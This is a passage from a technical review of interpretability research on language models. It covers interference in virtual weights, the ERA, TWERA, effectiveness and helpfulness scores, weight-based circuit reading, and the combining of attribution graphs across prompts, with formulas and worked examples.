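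The note gives two definitions of interference, which can classify the same weight differently. The first splits every observed weight into an ideal part, which the model would have if it did not need to compress its features, and an interference part, which is the remainder. A weight of 0.7 whose ideal value is 1.0 has an interference part of −0.3. Under the second definition, a weight is real if deleting it raises the loss, and interference if the loss falls or stays the same. The weight of 0.7 then counts as entirely real. A weight with an ideal value of zero that happens to lower the loss, like the one in the Houston example, is pure interference under the first definition but real under the second.

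Both definitions take too much compute to apply in a large model. Finding the ideal weights requires building and optimising a matrix with an entry for every pair of features, and the loss test requires running the model over a lot of text once for every pair. The 18-layer model's largest transcoder has about 50 trillion pairs.

Olah and colleagues doubt that one could estimate the leakage from the known overlaps and subtract it, because the storage formula above, which adds up the contributions of separate connections, may be wrong for real networks. In their example, two features share a single dimension by pointing in opposite directions, and the model has to double each of them. The formula gives a stored weight of 2 + 2 = 4, but a weight of 2 is enough, because doubling the shared dimension doubles both features. The stored weight therefore looks more like the maximum of the two ideal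 weights than their sum.

A further experiment used a network trained on two groups of 100 features, where features from different groups never occurred together. The virtual weights between the groups varied more than those within a group and included very large negative ones. Overlap between features that never occur together does not raise the loss, so training does nothing to reduce it. Some of the largest weights in a model may therefore connect unrelated features, and a record of which features are active together should reveal them.

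### Weighting connections by how often the model uses them

Ameisen and colleagues tried two such corrections. Write $V_{st}$ for the virtual weight from source feature $s$ to target feature $t$, and $a_s$ and $a_t$ for their activations. Expected residual attribution (ERA) is

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{ERA}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)\, a_s\big]\, V_{st},$$

where the average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the tokens of a large body of text and $\mathbf{1}(a_t > 0)$ is 1 when the target is active and 0 otherwise. This is close to averaging the direct edges of many attribution graphs. A pair that is never active together gets zero, whatever its virtual weight.

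Weak activations of a feature are often hard to interpret, so they also used a version that gives more importance to tokens on which the target is strongly active. Target-weighted expected residual attribution (TWERA) is

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t\, a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}.$$

The fraction is the source's average activation, with each token counted in proportion to the target's activation there.

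The rankings differ in the following made-up example. Suppose four sources connect to a target that is active on ten of 1,000 tokens, with an activation of 9 on five of them and 1 on the other five.

| Source | Virtual weight | When the source is active | ERA | TWERA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | Never together with the target | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.10 | At 4, on the target's five strong tokens | 0.002 | 0.36 |
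| C | 0.10 | At 4, on the target's five weak tokens | 0.002 | 0.04 |
| D | 0.02 | At 20, on every token | 0.004 | 0.40 |

A has the largest raw weight. ERA and TWERA both remove it, and TWERA also separates B from C, which ERA treats alike. But both rank D first because it is strongly active all the time, even though it has the smallest weight in the table. D's contribution is the same on all 1,000 tokens, so it doesn't explain why the target is active on these ten.

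When Ameisen and colleagues sorted the game feature's connections by TWERA, many more of them were interpretable than in the raw list, and the sensible connections from that list remained. They also found that many connections with extremely small virtual weights had large TWERA values. TWERA therefore removes interference but also reorders the remaining connections according to activation statistics, so a reader may learn more about which features occur together than about how the weights connect them.

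They also checked how many virtual weights are used at all. They took 1,000 features that appear in attribution graphs for addition, then looked for tokens on which each feature was active together with any feature it connects to, in a sample of about 150 million tokens. Most of the small weights joined pairs that were never active together. So did a significant proportion of the extremely large positive weights, those beyond the 99.9999th percentile. Large negative weights were often unused too, but this is weaker evidence, because a strong negative weight can itself keep the target inactive. (Ameisen and colleagues describe these as results for the 18-layer model, whereas *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* attributes the finding of widespread unused weights to Claude 3.5 Haiku.)

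Ameisen and colleagues call this result only suggestive of interference, because a larger sample might contain tokens on which the unused connections matter. The sparsity of the features somewhat supports this caveat. With 88 of 10 million features active per token, an average feature is active on about one token in 114,000. Two unrelated features this sparse would both be active on about one token in 13 billion, so only about 1% of such pairs would be active together even once in 150 million tokens. It is therefore unsurprising that most pairs never coincide, but it is notable that some of the strongest positive weights in the model connect pairs like these.

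### What coactivation cannot correct

Both statistics multiply the virtual weight by a measure of how often two features are active together, but features can be active together without one having a useful effect on the other. For example, two features that both respond to the word "Texas" will often be active together. If their directions overlap by accident, the resulting weight between them gets a high score. The statistics therefore filter out interference only between features that are rarely active together.

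According to Olah and colleagues, avoiding interference weights was the main reason to study attribution graphs of single prompts. These graphs omit the great majority of interference weights, but an edge between two active features still includes any accidental overlap between them.

Both statistics also share the graphs' blind spot for successful inhibition, and they leave out every path through attention.

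Another objection, from Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) in *Circuit Insights*, is that TWERA's results are sensitive to the dataset that supplies the averages, because TWERA can differ so much from the raw weights. The same weights would get different scores on sports reports than on computer code. This reintroduces a dependence on inputs, which is a problem for a researcher who wants a description of the weights that holds on every input.

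The issue could matter for safety. Olah and colleagues mention a hypothesis that interference weights are one cause of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a model fail. Such inputs may combine features that never occur together in ordinary text, and an average over ordinary text gives the connections between those features a score of zero. Olah and colleagues think alignment research can probably set interference weights aside, but they say this claim needs serious scrutiny.

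Golimblevskaia and colleagues use a different filter that needs no dataset. For each transcoder feature, they keep only earlier features whose virtual weight to it is an outlier, more than three standard deviations from the average for that layer. They collect the tokens associated with those earlier features, run them through the model, and keep the ones that activate the later feature. The second step is needed because among 4,096 random weights, about five would exceed three standard deviations in the positive direction. For features that respond to particular tokens, the resulting descriptions were as good as or better than those of existing methods. Checking tokens in isolation does not help for features that depend on context, and Golimblevskaia and colleagues found that connections that looked strong in the weights did not always hold across contexts.

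Narrowing the set of features can also limit interference. Ameisen and colleagues did this by looking only at features active on addition problems.

### Testing the statistics where the answer is known

Olah and colleagues tested these methods on the toy network with about 200 real connections, counting a weight as real if deleting it raised the loss by more than 0.0001. They checked how well the real weights could be identified using measures that are easier to compute, namely the raw weight, expected attribution, its target-weighted form, and how often a connection is in use. The measures looked more promising when scored by how much of the loss their selected weights accounted for, rather than by how many real weights they identified. Scoring by loss is sensible because missing a trivial connection has little effect on the loss.

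Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka attribution*, rebuilt the toy network. To reproduce its behaviour reliably, they had to fix the compressing matrix at its starting values and train only the rest. They then compared ERA, TWERA, raw weights and coactivation frequency with methods that use the gradient of the loss, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each weight changes. One such method, expected gradients, averages the gradient at random points between the intact network and one with the weights removed. Their own method learns a score for ranking each weight. At each training step it draws a random number $k$, approximately keeps the $k$ weights with the highest scores while suppressing the others, and adjusts the scores to keep the loss low.

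Both approaches were clearly better than the usage statistics at finding the real connections, and they scored almost perfectly when the loss test defined which connections were real. This makes sense because ERA and TWERA measure how much a connection contributes to its target, while the gradient also reflects whether that contribution improved or worsened the output.

Arora and colleagues also question the loss test, because deleting weights one at a time ignores interactions between them. Two weights may each look dispensable because either can compensate for the other, so deleting both does harm that the test misses. They therefore kept only the top $k$ weights and measured the loss of the reduced network. Their learned ranking did best on this test, and for some values of $k$ the reduced network had a lower loss than the complete one. At least in this toy model, the interference weights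 together did enough harm that removing them improved the network.

The toy model has 16,384 virtual weights, so learning a score for each takes little compute. Learning a score for each of 50 trillion pairs would take far more, whereas ERA and TWERA need only activation statistics that researchers can collect as the model processes text. The comparison shows how much accuracy ERA and TWERA may lose, but it does not provide a replacement for them at full scale.

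### Interference weights in a trained language model

Results from toy networks don't show whether a model trained on text has large weights that only do harm. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) looked for such weights in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They trained a one-layer transformer on about 98 million tokens of English text and computer code. It has a 256-dimensional residual stream, four attention heads, 1,024 MLP neurons and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens. The model has no normalisation, so activations are never divided by a quantity that varies with the prompt, and each path between its nonlinear operations is a fixed product of matrices.

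They trained a transcoder with 4,096 features on the MLP layer and multiplied the weights along every path. The inputs are 4,096 tokens and 1,024 positions, 5,120 units in total. These numbers determine the sizes of the six resulting families of virtual weights. Families that involve attention have a separate set of weights for each of the four heads.

| Virtual weights | What they connect | Number |
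|---|---|---|
| Tokens to logits | The current token or position with each possible next token | 21.0 million |
| Tokens to features | The current token or position with each transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Features to logits | Each transcoder feature with each possible next token | 16.8 million |
| Tokens to logits through attention | An attended token or position with each possible next token | 83.9 million |
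| Tokens to features through attention | An attended token or position with each transcoder feature | 83.9 million |
| Query-key weights | Pairs of tokens or positions, which together determine attention | 104.9 million |

These add up to the 331 million virtual weights mentioned earlier, compared with 2.9 million parameters in the original model. With the transcoder's error added back on each token, the expanded version produces exactly the same outputs as the original.

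Training cannot adjust one virtual weight and leave the rest alone, because each of the 21 million weights from tokens to logits is a dot product of two 256-entry vectors, and each vector takes part in thousands of other dot products. A harmful weight can therefore remain if correcting it would damage more useful ones. Turner and colleagues note that, for the same reason, deleting a virtual weight does not correspond to any edit of the original parameters. They are measuring a property of the expanded description.

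In the main example, the model has to complete the word ACETYLCHOLINE by predicting "E" after "IN". Three paths contribute to the prediction, and none ranks "E" first. The top-scoring continuation is " Mrs" for the direct path from the current token and position, "ely" for attention, and "ATION" for the MLP layer. The model predicts "E" because it is the only continuation that gets a fairly high score from all three.

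The largest direct weight from the token "IN" goes to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data. Badly chosen features can't explain this odd connection, because the path runs straight from tokens to logits without a transcoder, and the units at both ends are vocabulary entries.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

Turner and colleagues judge a weight by its effectiveness (whether it changes the model's output) and its helpfulness (whether that change is an improvement), rather than by its size.

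Effectiveness estimates how far the model's output probabilities would shift without the weight. Let $a$ be the list of amounts that the weight adds to each logit on some token, and $p$ the model's probabilities for the next token. Then

$$\text{effectiveness} = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}_p(a)\big],$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_p(a)$ is the variance of $a$ when each vocabulary entry counts in proportion to its probability. The variance is the right quantity because adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. For a weight $w$ that affects a single logit $j$ and has a source activation of $s$, the formula becomes

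$$\tfrac{1}{2}\, w^2\, \mathbb{E}\big[s^2\, p_j (1 - p_j)\big].$$

The factor $p_j(1-p_j)$ demotes "utions". For example, suppose two weights have the same source. One has a size of 2 and promotes a token to which the model gives a probability of one in a million, and the other has a size of 1 and promotes a token with a probability of 0.1. The smaller weight is about 22,500 times as effective, because the other paths have made the larger weight's token so improbable that promoting it has almost no effect.

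Turner and colleagues treat ERA and TWERA as rough stand-ins for effectiveness, and find that a version of expected attribution gives quite similar scores. Effectiveness has the advantage of counting only effects that reach the output. For weights into features, it also recalculates whether the feature would be active without the weight, so it can detect inhibition that keeps a feature inactive.

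Helpfulness is the average change in loss when someone removes the weight, which is the loss test from the toy model. For a weight into a single logit it has an exact formula:

$$\text{helpfulness} = \mathbb{E}\big[\log\big(1 - p_j(1 - e^{-sw})\big) + sw\,\mathbf{1}(j = y)\big],$$

where $y$ is the token that actually comes next. Take a weight that adds 1 to the logit of a token with a probability of 0.1. When a different token comes next, removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.065. When the promoted token does come next, removal raises the loss by about 0.935. The weight is therefore helpful overall if its token is the right answer more than about 6.5% of the time.

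The promoted token "utions" is never correct after "IN", so the second term is always zero. The first term is always negative because the weight is positive, so the weight can only do harm in this model's training data. The harm is tiny, however, because the weight's effectiveness is about three orders of magnitude below that of the most effective weights from "IN".

Sorting the weights from "IN" by effectiveness puts "T" first and "E" second, followed by other capitalised continuations that make phonetic sense. Effectiveness distinguishes the weights in this set much more sharply than size does. The typical virtual weight is about a third as large as the largest, while the typical effectiveness is 10,000 times smaller than the maximum.

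Some large weights are helpful. For example, a feature for Chinese text connects most strongly to a full stop used in East Asian writing and to the bytes that begin Chinese characters. But a feature for the ends of French and other European words connects most strongly to tokens in Arabic script, which is misleading. Sorting connections by effectiveness moves the Arabic tokens down the list, but some of the most harmful weights stay mixed in with helpful ones.

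A large weight can also mislead when a second path cancels its effect. One feature is strongly active only on newline tokens, mostly in blocks of code declarations. Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text, its weight from the newline token is weakly positive, and its most negative weights come from other whitespace tokens. A reader of this list would conclude that the feature depends on position, because the list correctly shows one path from positions but omits another, through attention, that nearly cancels it. The sum of the two effects varies by at most about 30% of what the feature needs to become active. The useful input comes from attention to earlier code tokens such as "public". The negative weights from other whitespace tokens raise the amount of this input the feature requires, so in effect only newlines activate it. These negative weights and the weight from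 the newline token were the most effective.

### How much remains after removing interference

To survey the whole model, Turner and colleagues sampled 1,111 weights at all levels of effectiveness. The least effective weights necessarily had helpfulness near zero, and the middle range contained both helpful and harmful weights. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each of the six families the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one. The weights that most influence the output are therefore almost all helpful, as one would expect, since training gains little from correcting weights that barely affect the output.

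They then deleted weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on text that had not been used to train the model or compute the scores. Removing 45% of the weights raised the loss by 0.00015 nats, removing 70% raised it by 0.01, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. The trained model's loss is about 4.9 nats lower than that of random guessing over the vocabulary, so the 0.07 increase is about 1.4% of that improvement. Removing weights in order of size raised the loss much more. Performance suffered badly when only 1% of the weights remained, which is about as many weights as the original model has parameters.

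Removing 85% of 331 million weights leaves 50 million, 17 times the number of parameters in the original model. That is too many for anyone to read, whereas the hope had been that removing interference would leave a short list.

To see whether a better score could shorten the list, Turner and colleagues estimated the helpfulness of 7,765 randomly chosen weights over a billion tokens. Of these, 47.6% had a positive mean and 12.7% had no effect. If the sample is representative, about 158 million weights help the model at least slightly. The 47.6% figure is weak evidence on its own, because roughly half the weights would have a positive mean even if the effects were pure noise around zero. But tens of percent remained positive even when they counted only weights whose 95% confidence interval excluded zero.

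This is less discouraging if one can accept losing some of the help, because the total is concentrated in few weights. By their estimate, 2.43% of the weights would account for 90% of it, and 13.6% for 99%. The smaller set contains about 8 million weights, almost three times the number of original parameters. If all 8 million were easy to interpret, that many might be acceptable for a readable model, but finding them would require computing the helpfulness of every weight, which takes a lot of computation even for a model of this size.

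Turner and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is the choice of units. The same computation can need many connections between one set of units and few between another. For example, a model may learn that tokens which end a word tend to precede tokens which begin one. With 1,000 tokens of each kind, this takes a million token-to-token weights, all of them helpful. With one unit for "ends a word" and another for "begins a word", it takes a single connection between the two units, plus 2,000 that assign tokens to them. No method of deleting weights can turn the million into that single connection. Turner and colleagues suspect that no score for individual weights would do much better than theirs, and that new units, perhaps for languages or parts of speech, are more promising.

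The argument is plausible, but Turner and colleagues' experiments don't establish it. They show that the model is dense in terms of tokens and transcoder features, but they don't identify any units in which it is sparse. The estimates of helpfulness come from deleting one weight at a time, and toy results from Arora and colleagues suggest that a ranking learned from joint deletions can do better. The loss test also counts a weight as real if it helps slightly through chance overlap. Some of the density may be specific to this setup, since Turner and colleagues acknowledge that several of the transcoder's features respond to more than one kind of input and that the model's loss was still falling when training stopped. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) instead makes the weights sparse during training, and reports circuits about 16 times smaller than those in dense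 models with a similar loss.

A one-layer model also lacks the connections between features that attribution graphs mainly describe. Its transcoder features receive input from tokens and positions and send output to logits, so the experiment measures no weights like the one from a Texas feature to an Austin feature. In a deeper model, both ends of such a weight would be learned features whose directions may be slightly wrong, and the signal it carried would go through further layers before reaching the output. Interference could accumulate over those layers, or later layers could filter it out, and a one-layer experiment can't show which happens. Turner and colleagues chose the small model so that they had enough compute for the most accurate measurements. They say that neither effectiveness nor helpfulness scales well to frontier models, except in some cases where weights lead directly to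 logits. For other weights in those models, researchers still depend on statistics that take less compute, such as ERA and TWERA.

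## Do circuits read from the weights alone match graphs traced on prompts?

Researchers can check which weights to trust by testing them against prompts. They can predict from the weights what will activate a feature, then run text through the model to see if they were right. They can also compare a feature's strongest connections in the weights with its strongest connections in an attribution graph. So far they have mostly done this for a few features at a time.

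### Guessing what a feature does without seeing the text

Dunefsky and colleagues took the dot product of a feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding, which gives each token's direct contribution to the feature. They call the resulting list of scores a de-embedding. For one feature in the first layer of GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, the top tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Polish and other Eastern European surnames.

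Features in later layers get much of their input from other features, so for these later features Dunefsky and colleagues ranked the first-layer features by virtual weight and read the de-embeddings of the top ones. To follow a path through an attention head, they multiplied the later feature's encoder vector by the transpose of the head's output-value matrix. This gave them a direction at the head's input, which they could use to rank tokens and earlier features in the same way.

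They tested this in nine blind case studies on randomly chosen features from the ninth layer. They could see how active a feature was at each position of a prompt and which earlier features contributed, but they could not see the text. In seven of the studies they also hid which first-layer features were active, since these often reveal the words. After settling on a guess, they looked at the texts that activated the feature most.

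Dunefsky and colleagues correctly guessed, without seeing the prompt, that a feature detects semicolons in citations such as "(Vaswani et al. 2017; Elhage et al. 2021)". The feature was strongly active on the prompt's 37th token. Two of its main inputs there had semicolons at the top of their de-embeddings. A feature for years contributed from the previous token, and an open bracket contributed from further back. Another input came from a feature whose strongest fixed connections were to first-layer features for Eastern European and English surnames.

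Many of the texts that activated this feature had a comma before the year, but the circuit contained no comma feature. This was also correct, since the feature's activation was 12.5 on a citation with the comma and 12.1 on the same citation without it. However, when transcoders replaced all the preceding MLP layers, both activations fell to about 4.9, so the circuit had the right inputs but accounted for less than half of the activation.

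They graded five of their nine guesses as successes, two as mostly successful and two as failures. One of the successes was the guess that a feature was largely uninterpretable. In one of the mostly successful cases, they guessed that the feature responded to past-tense synonyms of "to catch", because the weights pointed to "caught", "captured" and "catch". The feature responds to "caught", mainly as a participle. Its activation was 20.0 on "He was caught" and 0.8 on "He caught the ball". With transcoders in place of the earlier MLPs, the figures were 16.5 and 9.0, so the transcoders had lost much of the distinction, and nobody could have recovered it from their weights.

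One failure was a feature that depends on the surrounding context. Dunefsky and colleagues guessed that it responded to phrases like "with a total estimated", which matched many of the strongest examples but not the weaker ones. They noted that directions traced back through attention heads tended to be harder to interpret, in this study and others.

The success rate is encouraging given so little information, but it doesn't show that weights alone are enough, because in every study the researchers used activations on real prompts to choose which connections to follow.

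### Years and sums

The same paper compares fixed and prompt-dependent connections on a task that Hanna, Liu and Variengien analysed in 2023. GPT-2 small has to complete "The war lasted from 1737 to 17" with a number above 37. The 2023 analysis found that the MLP in layer 10 matters for this. Dunefsky and colleagues traced one prompt and found that features in that layer received their input through a particular attention head in layer 9.

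They then ran all 100 versions of the prompt, from 1700 to 1799, and selected the layer-10 features whose activation varied most. On these prompts, the strongest inputs through the layer-9 head came from first-layer features with two-digit numbers among their top tokens. When they ranked the same connections by weight alone, two-digit numbers appeared again. The top features activated on years in a certain range and promoted later years.

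Dunefsky and colleagues found this agreement somewhat unexpected, because only 100 of more than 50,000 tokens are two-digit numbers. Ten tokens drawn at random would include a two-digit number about 2% of the time, so the agreement is unlikely to be luck. Number tokens probably have similar embeddings, though, so several hits in one list should not count as independent evidence. The researchers also knew where to look in the weights, because they had already used prompts to identify the layer, the head and the features.

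The transcoder also gave a shorter description of layer 10 than the neurons did. When all but the top few units were set to zero, transcoder features preserved the behaviour better than the same number of neurons, as long as fewer than 24 were kept. Adding the 24th feature made performance drop sharply because it promoted all years about equally. Even the full transcoder did not match the original model.

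Ameisen and colleagues also began their analysis of addition with one prompt, "calc: 36+59=". In Haiku's graph, one path works out the final digit and others estimate the size of the sum. On the final-digit path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 feed a "lookup table feature" for that combination, which promotes features for sums ending in 5. Combined with an estimate that the sum is around 92, this gives 95.

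To test the graph, the researchers reversed the sign of the features for a number ending in 6. Haiku then answered 98, which has the right tens digit and the final digit of 9+9. By the same logic, reversing the features for 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The experiment is stronger evidence for separate paths than for any exact account of the arithmetic.

To see what these features do in other sums, Ameisen and colleagues plotted each one's activation over all two-digit additions, which describes it completely within that domain. They then used virtual weights between features active on such problems to extend the circuit to other sums, which they consider a success. The lookup feature's connection to sums ending in 5 is useful in both 36+59 and 46+29, so a fixed weight has the same role in many prompts.

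This is one of the clearest cases in which weights generalise a graph, but it depends on a narrow domain the researchers chose in advance. The direct weights also leave out the attention that brings information about the two numbers to the "=" token.

### Layers designed to be read without inputs

All these comparisons use transcoder weights. *Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) objects that transcoders bypass the MLPs, and proposes building models with a kind of MLP whose own weights can be analysed.

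Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024), in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, developed the idea. Many current models use gated MLPs, which multiply the input by two matrices, apply a nonlinear function to one of the results, and multiply the two together entry by entry. A bilinear MLP leaves out the nonlinear function:

$$g(x) = (Wx) \odot (Vx),$$

where $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication. A final matrix then produces the layer's output.

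Every output is now a weighted sum of products of two input entries. For any output direction, such as the direction of a feature, the weights alone determine a symmetric matrix $Q$ for which the output in that direction is

$$x^{\top} Q x = \sum_i \lambda_i (v_i \cdot x)^2.$$

The vectors $v_i$ are the eigenvectors of $Q$, and the $\lambda_i$ are its eigenvalues. The formula is exact for every input to the layer. Eigenvectors with small eigenvalues can often be dropped.

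Pearce and colleagues tested the method on a problem with a known answer. They trained a small bilinear network to decide whether an image of a digit resembled a particular "1" or its photographic negative. The weights produced one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector computed exactly that similarity. Earlier researchers had solved the same problem on a conventional network, but they needed the dataset and a hint.

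In a six-layer language model trained on simple stories, one feature is active after words like "not" and promotes positive words such as "good". According to the weights, it needs both a negation and a negative sentiment in its input. Suppose perpendicular unit vectors $n$ and $b$ represent these two inputs, and $Q$ contains only their interaction, with strength $q$. The eigenvectors are then $(n+b)/\sqrt{2}$ with eigenvalue $q$ and $(n-b)/\sqrt{2}$ with eigenvalue $-q$. If only $b$ is present, the eigenvectors contribute $q/2$ and $-q/2$, which cancel. If both inputs are present, the total is $2q$. The real feature had two outlying eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, which fit this pattern.

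Pearce and colleagues then compared this account with the model's behaviour on text. Values computed from the two eigenvectors alone had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's real activation, and 0.76 when the activation was large. They say they cherry-picked this circuit. But in a broader test on three language models of up to 335 million parameters, using two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features, counting only inputs on which the feature was active.

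The features still came from sparse autoencoders trained on activations, and how readable the same model weights look can depend heavily on the autoencoder. When Pearce and colleagues trained one 16 times as long, its reconstruction error fell only from 0.17 to 0.15, but the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59.

The bilinear architecture reduces performance only slightly. The bilinear model was about 6% less data-efficient than one with the usual gated layers, but the two performed equally well when trained for the same amount of time. Converting TinyLlama, an existing 1.1-billion-parameter model, raised the loss by about 0.05 compared with ordinary further training, and the gap was still closing. The method applies only to models built or retrained with bilinear layers, and it analyses one MLP layer at a time without explaining attention. Its eigenvectors also have to be perpendicular,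 which the model's real features may not be.

### The same feature in both descriptions

Golimblevskaia and colleagues compared the two descriptions directly in Gemma-2-2B. Their weight-based method, WeightLens, is the filter described earlier. It keeps only outlying virtual weights and tokens that activate a feature on their own. It also projects each feature onto the vocabulary, as Dunefsky and colleagues did. WeightLens works from early layers to late ones, so a feature can inherit candidate tokens from the features that feed into it.

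They chose a feature in layer 20 that responds to the word "all" and drew its attribution graph for the prompt "The team completed all". The table compares the two descriptions of this feature's inputs, and of the inputs to a layer-18 feature that feeds it.

| Feature | Top tokens by weight | Largest contributions on the prompt | Earlier features found by both methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| "All" feature, layer 20 | "Penh", "Gaulle", "Permanente" | Embedding of "all" (8.91), layer-18 feature (8.03) | The layer-18 feature and one in layer 16 |
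| "All" feature, layer 18 | "All", "all", "ALL" | Embedding of "all" (60.67), a layer-0 feature (8.39) | The layer-0 feature |

Both methods found three of the same connections between features. Only the graph contained the connections that depended on earlier words in the prompt.

The vocabulary projection worked for the layer-18 feature but failed for the layer-20 one. "Penh" and the other top tokens did not activate the layer-20 feature when Golimblevskaia and colleagues ran them through the model. In the graph, that feature's largest input was the embedding of "all". These results are compatible because a graph measures only the contributions of tokens in its prompt, not those of the rest of the vocabulary. An embedding's edge can also include paths through attention, which the projection omits.

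We can estimate whether three matches could be a coincidence. These transcoders have about 16,000 features per layer, so roughly 320,000 features precede layer 20. If the weights from these features into the layer-20 feature followed a normal distribution, about 430 would be more than three standard deviations above average. If 40 features per layer, or 800 in total, are active on "all", about one of the 430 corresponding features would be active by chance. One match between an active feature and an unusually large weight would therefore mean little. A match with the largest weight would be less likely to be a coincidence, since a randomly chosen feature has only a 1 in 400 chance of being active.

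That baseline is too easy to beat, however, because the two lists are not independent. The virtual weight contributes to the edge, so active features with large virtual weights will tend to have large edges. We mainly learn that the strongly connected features were active on this prompt. Even this is unsurprising for the layer-18 feature, which responds to the same word as its target.

The matches probably reflect real connections, because they are strong and the features' meanings fit well. But Golimblevskaia and colleagues offer them as an illustration and say they cannot guarantee that the connections appear in every context containing "all". Estimating how often such matches occur would require testing many features and prompts and controlling for chance matches.

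### Features that depend on tokens and features that depend on context

Features for a single word are the easiest to describe from weights. Golimblevskaia and colleagues obtained validated descriptions from weights for 58.8% of all the features they analysed in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma-2-2B and 25.4% in Llama-3.2-1B. Different teams trained the three sets of transcoders, so the differences may not come from the language models alone.

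The share was highest in early layers, because many of their features respond reliably to particular tokens. It fell in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, but not in those of GPT-2. Golimblevskaia and colleagues suggest that the rotary position embeddings in the two newer models may be responsible. Gemma's layer 12 had few token-based features, and most of its features were extremely dependent on context. The share partly recovered in later layers, which have features that link a word to a likely continuation, such as "apologize" to "for".

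A language model scored the descriptions. On about 250 features per layer in Gemma, WeightLens scored at least as high on clarity as descriptions based on activating texts. Clarity measures whether text written to fit the description activates the feature. WeightLens also did well on responsiveness, which measures whether the feature is more active on matching text than on other text. It did worse on purity, which falls when a feature is also active on text the description does not cover. This suggests that reading the weights often reveals a real trigger but misses others that depend on context.

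For example, one feature for plotting code is active in Python programs that use the matplotlib library, and one of its strong inputs is a feature for words such as "plots" and "plotted". The connection makes sense, but WeightLens rejects those words because they don't activate the plotting-code feature on their own. It keeps "receptor", which does. The resulting description is correct about one token but leaves out the feature's main use. Without the check, though, WeightLens would accept unrelated connections. One of the strongest weights into a feature for insects that live on plants, for instance, comes from a feature for questions and FAQ pages.

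These scores are only indirect evidence about circuits, since a description can name the right tokens even if the connections behind it are wrong. WeightLens found no valid description for some features, and the descriptions of those features based on activating texts were poor too.

For features that need context, Golimblevskaia and colleagues developed a second method, CircuitLens, which starts from prompts. It samples 100 texts across a feature's full activation range and computes which earlier tokens contributed through attention heads. It then hides the other tokens and asks a language model to describe the remaining pattern. A fuller version adds the output tokens the feature influenced.

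One layer-12 feature seemed to be active on unrelated words until some tokens were excluded. The remaining tokens showed that it responds to things the text has already mentioned or marks as definite, with words such as "the", "this" or "former", a pattern that no list of triggering tokens could express.

They scored CircuitLens the same way. Its descriptions from 24 million tokens of text were competitive with those of existing methods, including one that used 2.3 billion. With the larger dataset, it did best, particularly on the measures of what activates a feature. Adding the tokens from WeightLens made the results depend less on the choice of dataset.

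CircuitLens also groups a feature's texts by which earlier features and attention heads contributed to the activation. Features in Gemma's layer 0 averaged 1.05 groups, so nearly every text activated a given feature in the same way. The average was 4.5 in layer 7 and just under 3 in layers 12 and 21. These numbers depend on the clustering settings, but they may explain why agreement is harder to find beyond the earliest layers. A typical layer-7 feature has several sets of inputs that activate it in different contexts. A graph of one prompt shows one of these sets, whereas a ranking by weight combines them all and omits the attention that selects among them.

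## Do graphs from many prompts add up to one description of the model?

Researchers can try to get around the limits of a single attribution graph by tracing many prompts and combining the results. They can average the edges, keep only the edges that recur, pool every edge they find, or group nodes that play similar roles. The combined result describes the model only if the graphs are compatible, and even perfectly accurate graphs may not be.

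Earlier work used "local" and "global" differently. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (Ge, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) traced circuits through learned features in GPT-2 small. Its local circuits explain one intermediate feature, and its end-to-end circuits explain the output. Both account for particular behaviours, such as closing brackets, so even an end-to-end circuit is not global in the sense of holding on every input.

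### Averaging edges

Averaging is the simplest way to combine graphs, but it can hide a strong connection. Suppose a feature on an earlier token reaches a target feature through two attention heads, and the output-value product is +1 for head A and −1 for head B. The edge is then the source feature's activation multiplied by the difference between head A's attention and head B's.

| Prompt | Source activation | Attention, head A | Attention, head B | Edge |
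|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +2 |
| Second | 4 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −2 |
| Third | 6 | 0.75 | 0.25 | +3 |
| Fourth | 6 | 0.25 | 0.75 | −3 |

The edge averages zero, although the source strongly affects the target on every prompt. A weak edge of 0.5 on all four prompts would rank above it. Averaging absolute values gives 2.5 and keeps the edge, but an edge of +2.5 on every prompt gets the same score. Attention can switch like this between nearly identical prompts, as it does in Haiku when the question changes from whether a banana is yellow to whether it is red.

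Direct edges between transcoder features cannot cancel in this way, because activations are never negative and virtual weights are fixed. Cancellation can occur for paths through attention and in graphs whose nodes are neurons, since a neuron's activation can be negative.

Averages also dilute rare connections. An edge of 10 that appears on one prompt in a hundred has the same average as an edge of 0.1 that appears on all of them. The first might be a mechanism for an unusual situation, and the second might be interference. Their ranks would also change with a different set of prompts.

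Sorting the prompts before averaging helps. Golimblevskaia and colleagues did something similar when they grouped a feature's texts by which inputs had activated the feature. But a typical middle-layer feature has several groups, so this produces several descriptions of it, and someone still has to work out how they are related.

### Grouping nodes by their roles across prompts

Researchers usually merge features into supernodes by hand, one prompt at a time. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automated this step and based it on a whole set of prompts. Its graphs used MLP neurons from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as nodes, but the method would also accept graphs of transcoder features.

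ADAG traces a graph for each prompt and discards neurons that contribute little to the five highest logits. It then uses gradients to estimate how much each token of the prompt contributed to each remaining neuron's activation, and how much that neuron contributed to each of those logits. These two lists of estimates form the neuron's attribution profile. The profile can capture influences from far back in the text, which matter in most of the model. In a test on randomly chosen neurons, the preceding eight tokens explained a neuron's activation well only in the first three layers.

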